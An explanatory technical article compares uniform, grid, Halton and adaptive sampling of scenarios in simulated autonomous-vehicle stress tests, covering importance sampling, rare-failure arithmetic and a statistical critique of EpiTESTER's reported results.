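# Adaptive versus uniform sampling of environment parameters in autonomous vehicle stress tests

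## How a simulated stress test samples its scenarios

A simulated stress test of an autonomous vehicle runs the vehicle's driving software in a virtual world and varies the conditions until the software fails, such as by hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road. The tester can move other cars, thicken the fog, lower the sun or corrupt a sensor reading without putting anyone at risk. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this scenario-based testing as widely adopted. Scenarios can come from expert knowledge or driving data, but they often come from a search algorithm that explores the range of possible conditions.

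Driving on real roads until something goes wrong takes too long. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, cite a RAND Corporation calculation that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that a system is 20% safer than the average human driver. Simulation removes the danger and much of the expense, but testers can still run only a limited number of the infinitely many possible scenarios.

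The simplest way to choose scenarios for those runs is uniform sampling, which gives every option the same probability. It is a form of static sampling, in which the tester fixes the probabilities, equal or not, before the test starts. Adaptive sampling uses simulation results to shift the probabilities towards conditions in which the software does badly. State-dependent sampling changes the probabilities with the current driving situation, so a pedestrian may be more likely to step out when the car is close. How much adaptive or state-dependent sampling improves on uniform sampling depends heavily on what "uniform" meant in the comparison and on how rare failures were to begin with.

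### The testing loop

A test needs a system under test and a set of scenario parameters. The system under test is the driving software or driver-assistance function whose failures the tester is looking for, and the parameters are the quantities the tester can set. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of description. A functional scenario, such as "a pedestrian crosses in fog", becomes a logical scenario when each parameter is given a range. Sampling picks one value from each range, which produces a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

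*EpiTESTER* (Lu, Ali and Yue, 2023) gives a typical set of ten parameters for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Five describe a pedestrian: distance along the road and across it (up to 10 metres either way), two components of orientation, and a walking speed between 0.94 and 1.43 metres per second. Three describe another car: its position, up to 20 metres away in each direction, and whether it starts by keeping its lane, moving left or moving right. The other two are the height of the sun, from midnight to midday, and the density of the fog, from 0 to 100. The other car must start at least 5 metres from the tested vehicle, so that its starting position does not itself cause the violation.

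Once the values are set, the simulator runs the scene in small time steps. At each step, it sends camera and other sensor data to the driving software, receives steering, throttle and brake commands, and updates the scene.

A failure detector then decides whether the run counts as a failure. The rule can be broad. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) counts a collision, a traffic infraction or an unfinished route. A yes-or-no result gives a search little guidance because it doesn't show which passing runs came close to failure, so most methods also record a graded measure of danger. The most common is the minimum distance between the tested vehicle and any other object during the run, which lets the search treat a miss by half a metre as more promising than a miss by eight. Another is time to collision, the time until impact if both parties keep their present speed and path.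 A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds.

These measures only approximate danger, and Zhang and colleagues note that the scenarios flagged this way are not necessarily the critical ones. For example, a car that creeps past a parked van with half a metre to spare scores badly on minimum distance but is not in danger.

The last step is to choose the next scenario, and the loop repeats until the simulation budget, the permitted number of runs or hours, runs out. Zhong and colleagues classify methods by how often they use results to make this choice. Non-adaptive methods fix all their scenarios in advance. Run-by-run methods choose the next scenario or batch after the previous one finishes. Step-by-step methods use feedback at every time step during the simulation. Of the 32 works in their survey, 5 were non-adaptive, 24 were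 run-by-run and 3 were step-by-step.

Genetic search is the most popular of the run-by-run methods. It keeps a population of scenarios, each a list of parameter values, simulates each one and scores its fitness, for example by minimum distance (lower is better). It then selects good scorers as parents, mixes their values to make new scenarios (crossover), changes some values at random (mutation) and simulates the offspring. If one parent has a pedestrian close to the lane and another has thick fog, a child may have both. The searches that Lu and colleagues compare use a population of 20 and stop after 1,000 evaluations. Most genetic searches draw their first population at random, so they start as random sampling and depart from it only as scores accumulate. They are not guaranteed to converge on the worst scenario, and they can score a scenario only after its run ends.

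Reinforcement learning can change the scene while the simulation runs. The tester's program is the learner, and it controls the tested car's surroundings rather than the car itself. At each step it observes a state (positions, speeds, weather), takes an action that changes the scene, and receives a reward that is higher the closer the car comes to a violation. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, use small actions, such as raising the fog by 2.5 points or the pedestrian's speed by 0.05 metres per second. Over many attempts the program builds a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. In Q-learning, the variant they use, the policy is based on a table that holds the expected sum of future rewards for every pair of state and action. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small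 probability it takes a random one. This exploration keeps it from settling too early on a mediocre strategy. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that reinforcement learning may need many simulations and that its training can be brittle.

### Four things called "uniform" or "random"

Nearly every paper on adaptive testing reports that its method outperforms a uniform or random baseline. These baselines are different procedures, so outperforming one may be no evidence that a method would outperform the others.

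The most literal form of uniform sampling makes every value in a parameter's range equally likely, as in the "random search" of Ramakrishna and colleagues. This already makes for a harsh test. If fog density ranges from 0 to 100, half of all runs have a density above 50, which is foggier than an ordinary commute. The result also depends on which ranges and units the tester chooses. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so sampling speed uniformly from 0 to 20 metres per second puts half the runs in the lowest quarter of the braking-distance range, whereas sampling braking distance uniformly would put only a quarter of them there.

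A second usage concerns which parameters the search may change. EpiTESTER is a genetic search that can "silence" a parameter, leaving its value unchanged for the moment, or "express" it, allowing it to change. In the baseline that Lu and colleagues call equal-probability, each parameter has a 0.5 chance of being silenced and a 0.5 chance of being expressed. The genetic search still generates the values, guided by minimum distance, so this baseline is a guided method in which only the selection of parameters to change is uniform. Lu and colleagues separately tested random scenario generation in a pilot study, found EpiTESTER significantly better at producing collisions, and left random generation out of the main experiment.

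If the surroundings change during a run, a tester can also choose uniformly among actions at each time step, but this does not make all conditions equally likely. Suppose a program raises or lowers the fog density by 2.5 points, with equal probability, at each of 16 steps. The increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the fog typically ends within about 10 points of where it began (2.5 times the square root of 16). Dense fog would require choosing "up" many times in a row, which almost never happens at random. A baseline of random actions can therefore be much weaker than one that draws the fog density directly from its range.

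Finally, "random" can mean drawn from the nominal distribution, the probabilities with which conditions are assumed to occur in real driving. Testers usually construct it from real-world data or expert knowledge, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024). Most draws produce uneventful scenarios, because most driving is uneventful. The nominal distribution may also depend on the current state, since a real pedestrian's next movement depends on where the cars are. Sampling can therefore be state-dependent without any learning. A genetic search over starting values, by contrast, learns from every batch but does not respond to the situation on the road once a run has begun.

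### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Corso and colleagues define three tasks: find any failure, find the most likely failure under the nominal distribution, and estimate the probability of failure. The first two are searches, which succeed once the tester finds a suitable example. The third is a measurement, judged by how close the estimate is to the true probability. Most work in the field has focused on search. Zhong and colleagues classify 28 of their 32 works as looking for special scenarios and 4 as estimating some aspect of the system's performance.

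The number of failures found in a search is a poor measure of risk on the road. If 60% of an adaptive sampler's runs end in a crash, that rate depends on both the driving software and the sampler, which deliberately chose difficult conditions. Zhong and colleagues warn against using such counts to rank driving systems, since an algorithm may be better at finding one system's failures than another's.

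Researchers also have to decide what to count. Two hundred crashes with the same pedestrian at nearly the same speed are probably one failure mode, meaning one distinct way in which the system fails. The works in the survey use seven different counting methods. Some count every failing run, others count only failing runs whose parameter values lie some distance apart, and others rely on the researchers' judgement.

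*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a tester who estimates the failure probability also finds failures along the way and can then easily identify the most likely one. But a tester who has only a set of crashes, without the probabilities used to sample them, cannot calculate a failure rate.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. All n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

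1 − (1 − p)^n

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n must fall to 0.05. When p is small, the required n is close to 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The table applies the exact formula to four failure probabilities, two of which are illustrations. Of the other two, 0.13 is the share of tests that failed when Ramakrishna and colleagues sampled uniformly on one of their two CARLA tracks (the other gave 0.17). The 0.000059 is the failure probability of a pedestrian crossing studied by Delecki and colleagues, who sample from the nominal distribution in a much simpler simulation. The times assume five minutes per run, the average that Ul Haq and colleagues report for CARLA.

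| Failure probability per run | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Time at five minutes per run | Largest possible gain in the share of failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 45 minutes | 3.3-fold |
| 0.13 | 22 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 7.7-fold |
| 0.000059 | about 50,800 | 176 days | about 17,000-fold |
| 0.00005 | about 59,900 | 208 days | 20,000-fold |

The last column follows from the limit that no sampler can make more than 100% of its runs fail. Where uniform sampling already fails three times in ten, a perfect adaptive method can raise the share of failures by a factor of 3.3 at most, and a tester who wants a single failure will find one within the hour with either method. Where the failure rate is 0.00005, uniform sampling is almost useless, and an adaptive method could raise the share by a factor of up to 20,000. A reported gain of "twice as many failures" therefore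 means little without the baseline's failure rate.

The probability p depends on both the software and how the scenarios are sampled. The same car may fail in 13% of runs when the weather is sampled uniformly over its whole range, but in only a tiny fraction of runs under realistic weather.

Read backwards, the formula also limits what a clean record can prove. After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as about 3/1,000, at 95% confidence. This applies only to runs drawn independently from one fixed distribution. An adaptive search that comes back empty-handed supports no such bound, since its later runs depend on its earlier ones. (The formula copes with scenarios whose outcome changes on a rerun, so-called flaky scenarios, so long as p is the overall chance that a fresh run fails.)

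### Estimating a failure rate from altered probabilities

The direct way to estimate a failure probability is Monte Carlo sampling: draw n scenarios from the nominal distribution, run them, and take the share that fail. Write F(x) = 1 if scenario x fails and 0 if it passes. The estimate is then

(1/n) × the sum of F(x) over all n runs

Uniform sampling gives an estimate of the failure probability p that is correct on average but very noisy when failures are rare. In that case, its typical relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of 10% requires about a hundred failures. At p = 0.00005, that takes about two million runs, or 19 years of computing at five minutes per run. At p = 0.3, a 10% error requires only about 230 runs.

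Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from a proposal distribution, a set of altered probabilities under which failures are more common, and then correcting for the alteration. Let d(x) be the nominal probability of a scenario and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Each run gets an importance weight w(x) = d(x)/q(x), and the estimate becomes

(1/n) × the sum of w(x) × F(x) over all n runs

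Take a crossing where only two things can happen. The pedestrian waits, with nominal probability 0.99, or steps out, with probability 0.01. The car always hits a pedestrian who steps out and never hits one who waits, so the true failure probability is 0.01. The tester now makes the pedestrian step out half the time. A run in which the pedestrian steps out has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a run in which the pedestrian waits has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Out of 100 runs, say 50 end in a collision. The raw share, 0.5, overstates the danger fifty times. The weighted estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.01, which is right. (The runs with weight 1.98 drop out of the sum because they did not fail.)

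If 46 collisions happen to occur instead of 50, the estimate is 0.0092, still close to 0.01. By contrast, a set of 100 nominal runs has a 37% chance of containing no collisions, which would make the estimate zero. The tester would need about 9,900 nominal runs to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

The ideal proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to its nominal probability, and the estimate would then have no noise. Corso and colleagues explain that this proposal cannot be constructed in practice because doing so requires the failure probability, which is what the tester is trying to estimate. Practical methods approximate it using the failures found so far.

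In a scene that changes over time, the tester draws quantities at every step, and the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps. Small differences between the nominal and proposal probabilities therefore compound. If the nominal probability is 1.1 times the proposal probability at each of 100 steps, the run's weight is nearly 14,000, and one such failing run can dominate the sum. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of quantities drawn, unless the proposal is well designed. Their crossing scenario has 100 steps, with five quantities drawn at each.

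The correction also requires the proposal to give a positive probability to every failure that has a positive probability under the nominal distribution. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning right on average. Suppose a cyclist at the same crossing swerves into the car's path with nominal probability 0.004, and the car hits the cyclist too. The true failure probability is now 0.014. If the proposal never produces the cyclist, the estimate will settle on 0.01 no matter how many simulations the tester runs. No weight in the data will look wrong, so the estimate can appear precise while missing a whole failure mode.

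## Samplers that learn from earlier runs, against random, grid and Halton sampling

The simplest adaptive samplers set the rain, traffic and time of day before each run and do not respond to the driving situation during it. ANTI-CARLA, a 2022 testing tool, offers two samplers of this kind and three static ones.

### How the five samplers choose a scenario

Random search draws each parameter uniformly from its range. Grid search tries every combination of a few preset values, so the number of runs grows quickly as values are added. With seven parameters, two values each make 128 combinations and three values each make 2,187.

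Halton sampling spreads scenarios more evenly than random sampling does. It gives each parameter a fixed sequence of fractions of its range. One parameter's sequence divides the range into halves, then quarters, then eighths (1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8), and another's divides it into thirds, then ninths (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, 7/9). The first scenario uses the first fraction from every sequence, the second scenario uses the second fraction, and so on. Each new scenario tends to fall in a gap between earlier ones.

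Random Neighborhood Search (RNS) samples scenarios at random from the whole range until one scores above a danger threshold. It then samples from a small region around that scenario, keeping precipitation, for instance, within 5 points of the risky value on a scale of 0 to 100. Once it has enough neighbours there (six in the main experiment), it goes back to sampling the whole range.

Guided Bayesian Optimization (GBO) uses all the earlier runs. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried scenario and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. Within limits on how far each parameter may move, it then picks the scenario with the highest value of

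predicted score + √β × uncertainty

The tester chooses β. The experiment used β = 30, which multiplies the uncertainty by about 5.5. A scenario with a predicted score of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.1 then gets 0.95 and ranks above one with a predicted score of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.02, which gets 0.81. At β = 1 the order reverses, and the search stays near scenarios already predicted to cause trouble.

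### More failures per run, but not always per hour

In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran all five samplers on the same car, which had a camera-based neural controller and a separate emergency brake. Each sampler produced 250 scenarios in CARLA, varying the weather, time of day, traffic, road segment and two camera faults. Each scenario's score was an estimate of collision risk plus a weighted count of traffic violations. A scenario counted as high-risk if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of an earlier calibration set. The last column below is calculated from the others.

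| Sampler | High-risk scenarios | Clusters of scenarios | Minutes for 250 scenarios | High-risk scenarios per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 2 | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 3 | 323 | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 2 | 315 | 34 |
| RNS | 83% | 6 | 332 | 38 |
| GBO | 92% | 4 | 897 | 15 |

GBO performed best per run but worst per hour. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, and GBO spent over two minutes more per scenario than random search, which took less than a minute and a half. On these figures, GBO would match random search per hour only if each simulation took about six minutes. GBO also had an advantage because it started from the random sampler's results.

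Actual violations were rarer than high-risk scores, which Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute to a well-trained controller and a working emergency brake. RNS produced more violations than GBO did. The clusters are weak evidence of diversity, because RNS samples batches of near neighbours and so creates clusters whether or not they correspond to different failure modes.

The ANTI-CARLA experiment counted real failures, but compared only random search and RNS. It tested Learning by Cheating, a camera-based driver from 2020 that had scored 100% on CARLA's original benchmark. Each sampler generated 100 tests in each of two virtual towns, varying cloud, rain, time of day and traffic. The driver failed 17% of the random search tests and 27% of the RNS tests in the first town, and 13% and 21% in the second.

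That is about 60% more failures per test. RNS also took longer, 384 minutes against 325 in the first town and 176 against 140 in the second, so the gain per hour was closer to 30%. Chance could explain part of the gain, since each sampler ran only one batch per town. By the usual test for two proportions, neither town's difference is significant at the 5% level alone, but the combined difference is. That test overstates the significance because it treats runs as independent, while RNS picks many of its runs for their closeness to earlier ones.

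Another advantage of RNS was that its failures clustered in heavy rain at dusk, which made the cause easier to guess. Random tests, however, could be reused to compare drivers. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran the second town's 100 random tests on another driver, TransFuser, which failed 23, mostly because the simulation timed out. Learning by Cheating had failed 13. Tests that RNS had selected to target Learning by Cheating's weak points would have biased that comparison.

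### Halton sampling against an optimizer

*Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (Molin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2023) studied a much simpler system, an automatic emergency brake that acts when an object comes within a set distance. The car followed another on a highway, and the leading car braked abruptly. The sampler chose the car's speed, from 9 to 11 metres per second, and the distance that triggers the brake, from 25 to 45 metres.

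The search was guided by robustness, a signed distance from violating a requirement. Suppose the requirement is that the gap never falls below 5 metres. A run with a smallest gap of 8 metres has a robustness of +3, and a run with a smallest gap of 4 metres has −1. The sign shows whether the run passed, and the size shows by how much it passed or failed. The actual requirement was stricter than avoiding a crash. Whenever the gap fell below a safe distance, calculated from both cars' speeds and a reaction time, the car had to brake at or above a minimum rate.

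GLIS starts with random scenarios, fits a smooth surface to their robustness values, and then looks for points where the surface is low, with a bonus for points far from those already tried. In 70 runs each, Halton sampling found 2 violations and GLIS found 11, mostly at high speeds and short trigger distances. This more than fivefold gain is far larger than that of RNS, but Halton sampling found violations in only 3% of its runs, which left GLIS far more room for improvement than RNS had.

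Molin and colleagues conclude that active sampling reaches critical scenarios sooner, while passive sampling covers the parameter space and shows which regions deserve a closer look. Passive sampling is their term for methods, such as Halton, that ignore the results of earlier runs.

They also found that the robustness values given to GLIS were noisy. The simulator needed values for more than 25 other parameters, including the weather, the vehicle models and the starting point on the highway, and these were not inputs to GLIS. The same speed and trigger distance could therefore give different robustness values. If a run goes badly because it happened to start on a bend, its speed will look dangerous on the fitted surface, and GLIS may use its next runs there needlessly. Holding the other parameters constant would remove the noise, but the test could then miss failures that happen only on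 bends.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

These results are dated, and they come from a 2020 research driver and a minimal braking function. The best recent check is on Apollo 7.0, a full driving stack from the Chinese company Baidu. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) varied four parameters of a rear-end situation from Chinese crash records: both cars' speeds, the gap between them and the leading car's braking. Steps of fixed size gave 60,480 possible scenarios, and each method was limited to 11,000 tests.

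Random sampling produced a crash in 4.4% of tests, a genetic search in 13.5%, and Zhou's method in 23.0%. Zhou's method changes one parameter of the current scenario to create a nearby one that hasn't been tested. It keeps the new scenario if it is more dangerous, and sometimes even if it is not, to avoid getting stuck. It also learns which kinds of change have led to more dangerous scenarios.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Zhou reports that the new method found 96.8% of the crash scenarios found by any method, while random sampling found 25.1%. That is a gain of 3.9 times, but the crash shares suggest 5.3. By either measure, the adaptive search clearly beat random sampling on an industrial system.

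*CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller advantage. It staged six kinds of encounter between two vehicles at intersections and ran 18,000 simulations with a genetic search and 18,000 with random parameters. The genetic search produced 3,249 collisions, 31% more than the 2,482 from random sampling. This is weak evidence about modern driving software, because the search also set the tested vehicle's own speed and braking.

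The genetic search ran for 30 generations. It produced only 10% more collisions than random sampling over the first 20, and 75% more over the last ten. A tester who stopped after 12,000 runs would have seen hardly any benefit. About half of the gain in the last ten generations came from learning to avoid parameter values from which the software could not build a working scene.

Shimanuki and colleagues also list three earlier comparisons in which random sampling caused a collision in about 4% of runs. Genetic search raised that rate to 7.5%, 13.3% and 30.7%, so a low baseline leaves room for a large gain but does not guarantee one.

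Other recent work omits random sampling and compares with a weaker baseline. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, report that Bayesian optimization found a motion planner's failures with orders of magnitude fewer simulations than a full grid of 1,331 scenarios. The car left the road in 56 of them, and the planner could not compute a path in 52. Bayesian optimization typically found each failure mode in fewer than 100 runs, but random sampling from the same grid would need only about 37 runs, on average, to find both.

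Random draws would also be more dependable than a badly tuned optimizer, with a less than 1% chance of missing either failure mode in 150 draws. One version of the optimizer always tried the scenario most likely to make the car stray further sideways than in any earlier run. It kept testing near the first off-road events it found, and missed a failure mode in 5 of 10 attempts, each limited to 150 runs. Thompson sampling, which randomly picks a surface consistent with the data and tests the scenario at its peak, found both modes in every attempt.

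Most of the newest studies assume guided search is useful and try to make it broader or less computationally demanding. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict whether a fast, crude simulator and a slow, realistic one will agree on a scenario's outcome. Scenarios with predicted agreement are run on the fast simulator. On two driving stacks that also run on real research vehicles, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the same genetic search using only the slow simulator. Every baseline was also a guided search, so the result does not show how random sampling would have performed.

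### Coverage against speed

Zhou's results quantify the trade-off that Molin and colleagues describe. Random sampling found about a quarter of the known scenarios in every category, from crashes to safe runs. The adaptive method found nearly all the known crashes but only 3.6% of the known safe scenarios. That is an excellent use of 11,000 tests for a developer who wants bugs to fix, but someone who has to map where the car is safe would miss most of the safe scenarios.

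The known crashes are only those that at least one tested method found, but the random sample can be used to estimate the total. Its 11,000 tests covered about 18% of the 60,480 scenarios, if none repeated, and found about 480 crashes, which suggests about 2,600 crash scenarios overall. The adaptive method's crash share implies that it found about 2,530 of these, or 96%, so it seems to have missed few.

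A search that finds failures quickly may also find fewer kinds of them. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) reports that AV-Fuzzer, a search that rewards small distances between vehicles, keeps returning to the same near-collision pattern. Another search, MOSAT, reached its first collision in 7 steps on average and found 9 distinct types of collision. The paper's own method took longer to reach its first collision but found 11 types.

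Some methods now build coverage into the search. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, generate random candidates and pick the one farthest from every scenario already run. They then adjust it with an algorithm that pulls scenarios towards predicted danger while pushing them away from one another, so they don't all end up at the same failure. This raised the rate of safety violations by up to 27.7% and scenario diversity by 9.6% over existing testing tools, in tests on Apollo, Autoware (another full driving stack) and a driver that is a single neural network.

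These samplers cover only the scenarios allowed by a template that someone wrote beforehand. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, point to a standard test in which the car ahead brakes. The template varies the two cars' speeds but has no parameter for roadworks, so neither a random nor an adaptive sampler using it will ever test the car among traffic cones.

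## A model that learns which scenario parameters to change: EpiTESTER

EpiTESTER tries to learn which parameters to change, whereas an optimizer such as GLIS learns which values of a parameter are dangerous. For example, if a pedestrian near the lane has already brought the car close to a collision, thicker fog might cause one, while moving the pedestrian might make one less likely.

The experiment includes a baseline that runs the same search with every probability set to 0.5, which isolates the benefit of the learned probabilities. Most of EpiTESTER's advantage over an ordinary genetic search comes from other parts of the method.

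### How the search decides what to change

The method's terms come from epigenetics, the study of how organisms switch genes on and off without altering them. Each scenario is a row of ten numbers, one per parameter, and each number is treated as a gene. The program scores scenarios and combines the good ones, as in any genetic search, and it uses minimum distance as the score.

The difference is a mask that locks some of the ten positions. Each position has a 0.2 probability of becoming the centre of a locked stretch, and a radius of 1 extends the lock to the positions on either side. If the program picks only position 4, it locks positions 3, 4 and 5. Crossover then exchanges values only at the unlocked positions. Which parameters lock together depends on their order in the list, so fog may be tied to the height of the sun just because they are next to each other in it.

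A locked value can still change because an extra step acts on a locked position with a probability of 0.01. That parameter's silencing probability then determines whether the step silences or expresses the parameter.

Lu and colleagues obtain the ten silencing probabilities from a transformer, a neural network that assigns attention weights to the parts of its input and draws more heavily on those with high weights. The network takes in camera images of the scene and LiDAR data, which are distance measurements from a laser scanner. They train it to predict the minimum distance between the tested car and anything around it. After training, the attention weights on the ten parameters serve as the silencing probabilities.

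To train it, Lu and colleagues simulated about 25,000 random scenarios and recorded the minimum distance in each. They kept only the roughly 5,000 in which the car came within 5 metres of something, and used four fifths of these for training and the rest for testing. On the test scenarios, the predictions were off by 0.16 metres on average, which they consider acceptable on a scale from 0 to 5 metres.

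That accuracy only indirectly supports the silencing probabilities. Two networks can predict distance equally well while assigning different attention weights to the parameters, and the test did not measure whether changing a high-weight parameter affects the outcome. The training data also excluded about 80% of the random scenarios, those where nothing came close to the vehicle. Genetic searches usually start from random scenarios, so most of the first population will probably be of a kind absent from the training data.

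It is also unclear what a high weight does. The abstract describes the method as computing the probability of gene expression, but the account of the training describes the attention weights as silencing probabilities. If fog has a weight of 0.3, the program could be letting the fog change in 30% of the decisions about it, or holding it constant in 30% of them. Either could be sensible. Expressing an influential parameter concentrates the changes where they have the most effect, while silencing it protects a dangerous value that the search has already found. A tester rebuilding the method would need to know which of these opposite strategies produced the results.

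EpiTESTER is adaptive because it learns its probabilities from simulation results, although it does so before the search begins. The probabilities also vary with the scene. They influence only the starting values of the next scenarios and do not change the scene while the car is driving.

### Four routes and 3,600 executions

The system under test was InterFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and LiDAR data and had ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard. It drove a simulated Tesla Model 3 along four routes. On the lane-change route, the car had to change lanes twice on a one-way road. On the two-lane route, it only had to keep its lane. The one-way-entry route led from a two-way road into a one-way road, and the four-lane route followed a two-way road with two lanes in each direction. On both of these routes, a red sedan was trying to move into the lane to its left. InterFuser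 could complete every route safely until the search added a pedestrian, another car and different weather.

Lu and colleagues compared three methods: EpiTESTER, the equal-probability version, and a plain genetic algorithm with no mask or silencing. They ran ten searches per route with each method, using 1,000 evaluations per search. Each search returned one scenario, which they ran another 30 times because its outcome can vary between runs. This gave 300 executions per method on each route and 3,600 in total.

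A collision rate of 90% here means that the final scenarios caused a collision in 90% of their reruns, whereas the failure rates of RNS and Zhou's method cover all the scenarios that a sampler tried. The collision rate does not count the dangerous scenarios found earlier in the search, and a method can contribute at most ten different scenarios per route.

### What the effect sizes mean

Lu and colleagues compare the methods with A12, the Vargha and Delaney effect size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen run of method A has a higher value than a randomly chosen run of method B, with ties counted as half:

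A12 = P(A > B) + ½ × P(A = B)

An A12 of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means that A always has the higher value. A higher A12 favours EpiTESTER for collisions, while a lower one favours it for minimum distance.

A collision either happens or doesn't, so the formula reduces to

A12 = 0.5 + (A's collision rate − B's collision rate) / 2

If A causes a collision in 80% of runs and B in 60%, A12 is 0.6. An A12 of 0.535 corresponds to a gap of 7 percentage points.

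The effect sizes below come from the preprint. The collision rates were calculated from its published statistics and could be off by about a percentage point.

| Route | A12 against equal probabilities | A12 against genetic algorithm | Collision rate, EpiTESTER | Collision rate, equal probabilities | Collision rate, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-change | 0.535 | 0.658 | 93% | 86% | 62% |
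| Two-lane | 0.573 | 0.698 | 73% | 58% | 33% |
| One-way-entry | 0.498 | 0.613 | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| Four-lane | 0.503 | 0.662 | 99% | 98% | 67% |

An effect size gives only the gap between two rates, so calculating the rates themselves requires a second statistic. For the one-way-entry and four-lane routes, that statistic is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The reported p-values, 0.705 and 0.478, are consistent with the effect sizes only if EpiTESTER and the equal-probability search each failed to cause a collision in three to five of their 300 executions. For the lane-change and two-lane routes, the second statistic is the reported correlation between collisions and minimum distance, and the calculation assumes that every collision has the same minimum distance.

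On the one-way-entry and four-lane routes, the equal-probability search already produced collisions in 98% or 99% of executions, so no method could have improved on it much. The A12 values of 0.498 and 0.503 on these routes are therefore weak evidence that the learned probabilities don't help. The other two routes are more informative. EpiTESTER cut executions without a collision by about half on the lane-change route and by about a third on the two-lane route.

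The plain genetic algorithm does much worse on all four routes. On average, EpiTESTER's collision rate is about 32 points higher than the genetic algorithm's, and the equal-probability search's is about 26 points higher. The learned probabilities account for the remaining 5 or 6 points. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore comes from the mask or some other difference between the two programs, and a tester could get that much without training a network.

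### A summary row that reverses the result

The preprint's row pooling all four routes gives the opposite impression. For collisions, the A12 is 0.519 against the genetic algorithm and 0.650 against equal probabilities. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the learned probabilities add 30 percentage points to the collision rate and that EpiTESTER barely beats the genetic algorithm.

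These two numbers appear to be swapped. Each route contributed the same number of executions, so for a yes-or-no outcome the pooled A12 should equal the average of the four per-route values. That average is 0.658 against the genetic algorithm and 0.527 against equal probabilities. The other measures show the same pattern. For minimum distance, the pooled A12 against the genetic algorithm is 0.481, although it is between 0.302 and 0.387 on every route.

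Even if the two numbers were swapped, both would still be about 0.008 too low. About 19 fewer collisions among EpiTESTER's 1,200 executions would explain both differences, so the pooled row may come from slightly different data. That discrepancy is minor, but the apparent swap is more serious because anyone who quotes 0.650 as the benefit of the learned probabilities overstates it more than fivefold.

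### Ten searches per route

Lu and colleagues report that EpiTESTER's advantage over equal probabilities is statistically significant on the lane-change and two-lane routes. They used a Mann–Whitney U test to compare 300 executions with 300 others, treating each as independent evidence. However, the 300 executions came from only ten searches. Running one scenario 30 times shows how reliably it causes a collision, but very little about whether another search would find a scenario as good.

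On the lane-change route, the 7-point gap is 21 executions. Each scenario accounts for 30 executions, so one unlucky search could produce the whole gap. On the two-lane route, the gap is 44 executions, or about one and a half scenarios.

If we make the extreme assumption that each final scenario either always causes a collision or never does, EpiTESTER succeeded in about 36 of its 40 searches, the equal-probability version in 34 and the genetic algorithm in 24. If two methods were equally good, a gap as large as 36 against 24 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, while a gap of 36 against 34 would arise easily.

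Real scenarios probably fall between always and never, which would make the evidence for the learned probabilities somewhat stronger than this. A better test would calculate one collision rate per search and compare the ten rates from each method. The advantage over the genetic algorithm looks well supported, but the advantage over equal probabilities is plausible and unproven.

### Five measures, but less than five times the evidence

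Besides collisions, Lu and colleagues measured minimum distance, the share of the route completed, an infraction score and a driving score. The infraction score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each with another vehicle and 0.65 for each with a fixed object. The driving score is the infraction score times the share of the route completed.

In most of the comparisons with equal probabilities, the infraction score adds almost no information beyond the collision result. Its A12 values on the lane-change, two-lane and one-way-entry routes are 0.465, 0.427 and 0.502, which are exactly 1 minus the A12 values for collisions. Minimum distance follows collisions nearly as closely, so wins on all three measures are largely the same result.

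Route completion is a separate measure, but it doesn't always reflect safety. The car got further under EpiTESTER than under the genetic algorithm on three of the four routes, which counts against EpiTESTER. When Lu and colleagues replayed the scenarios, they saw that InterFuser sometimes hit something and drove on, which raised its route completion, while the genetic algorithm's scenarios could leave it stuck in traffic or behind an obstacle. Route completion can therefore rate a scenario that blocks the car as a more successful test than one in which the car crashes and keeps driving.

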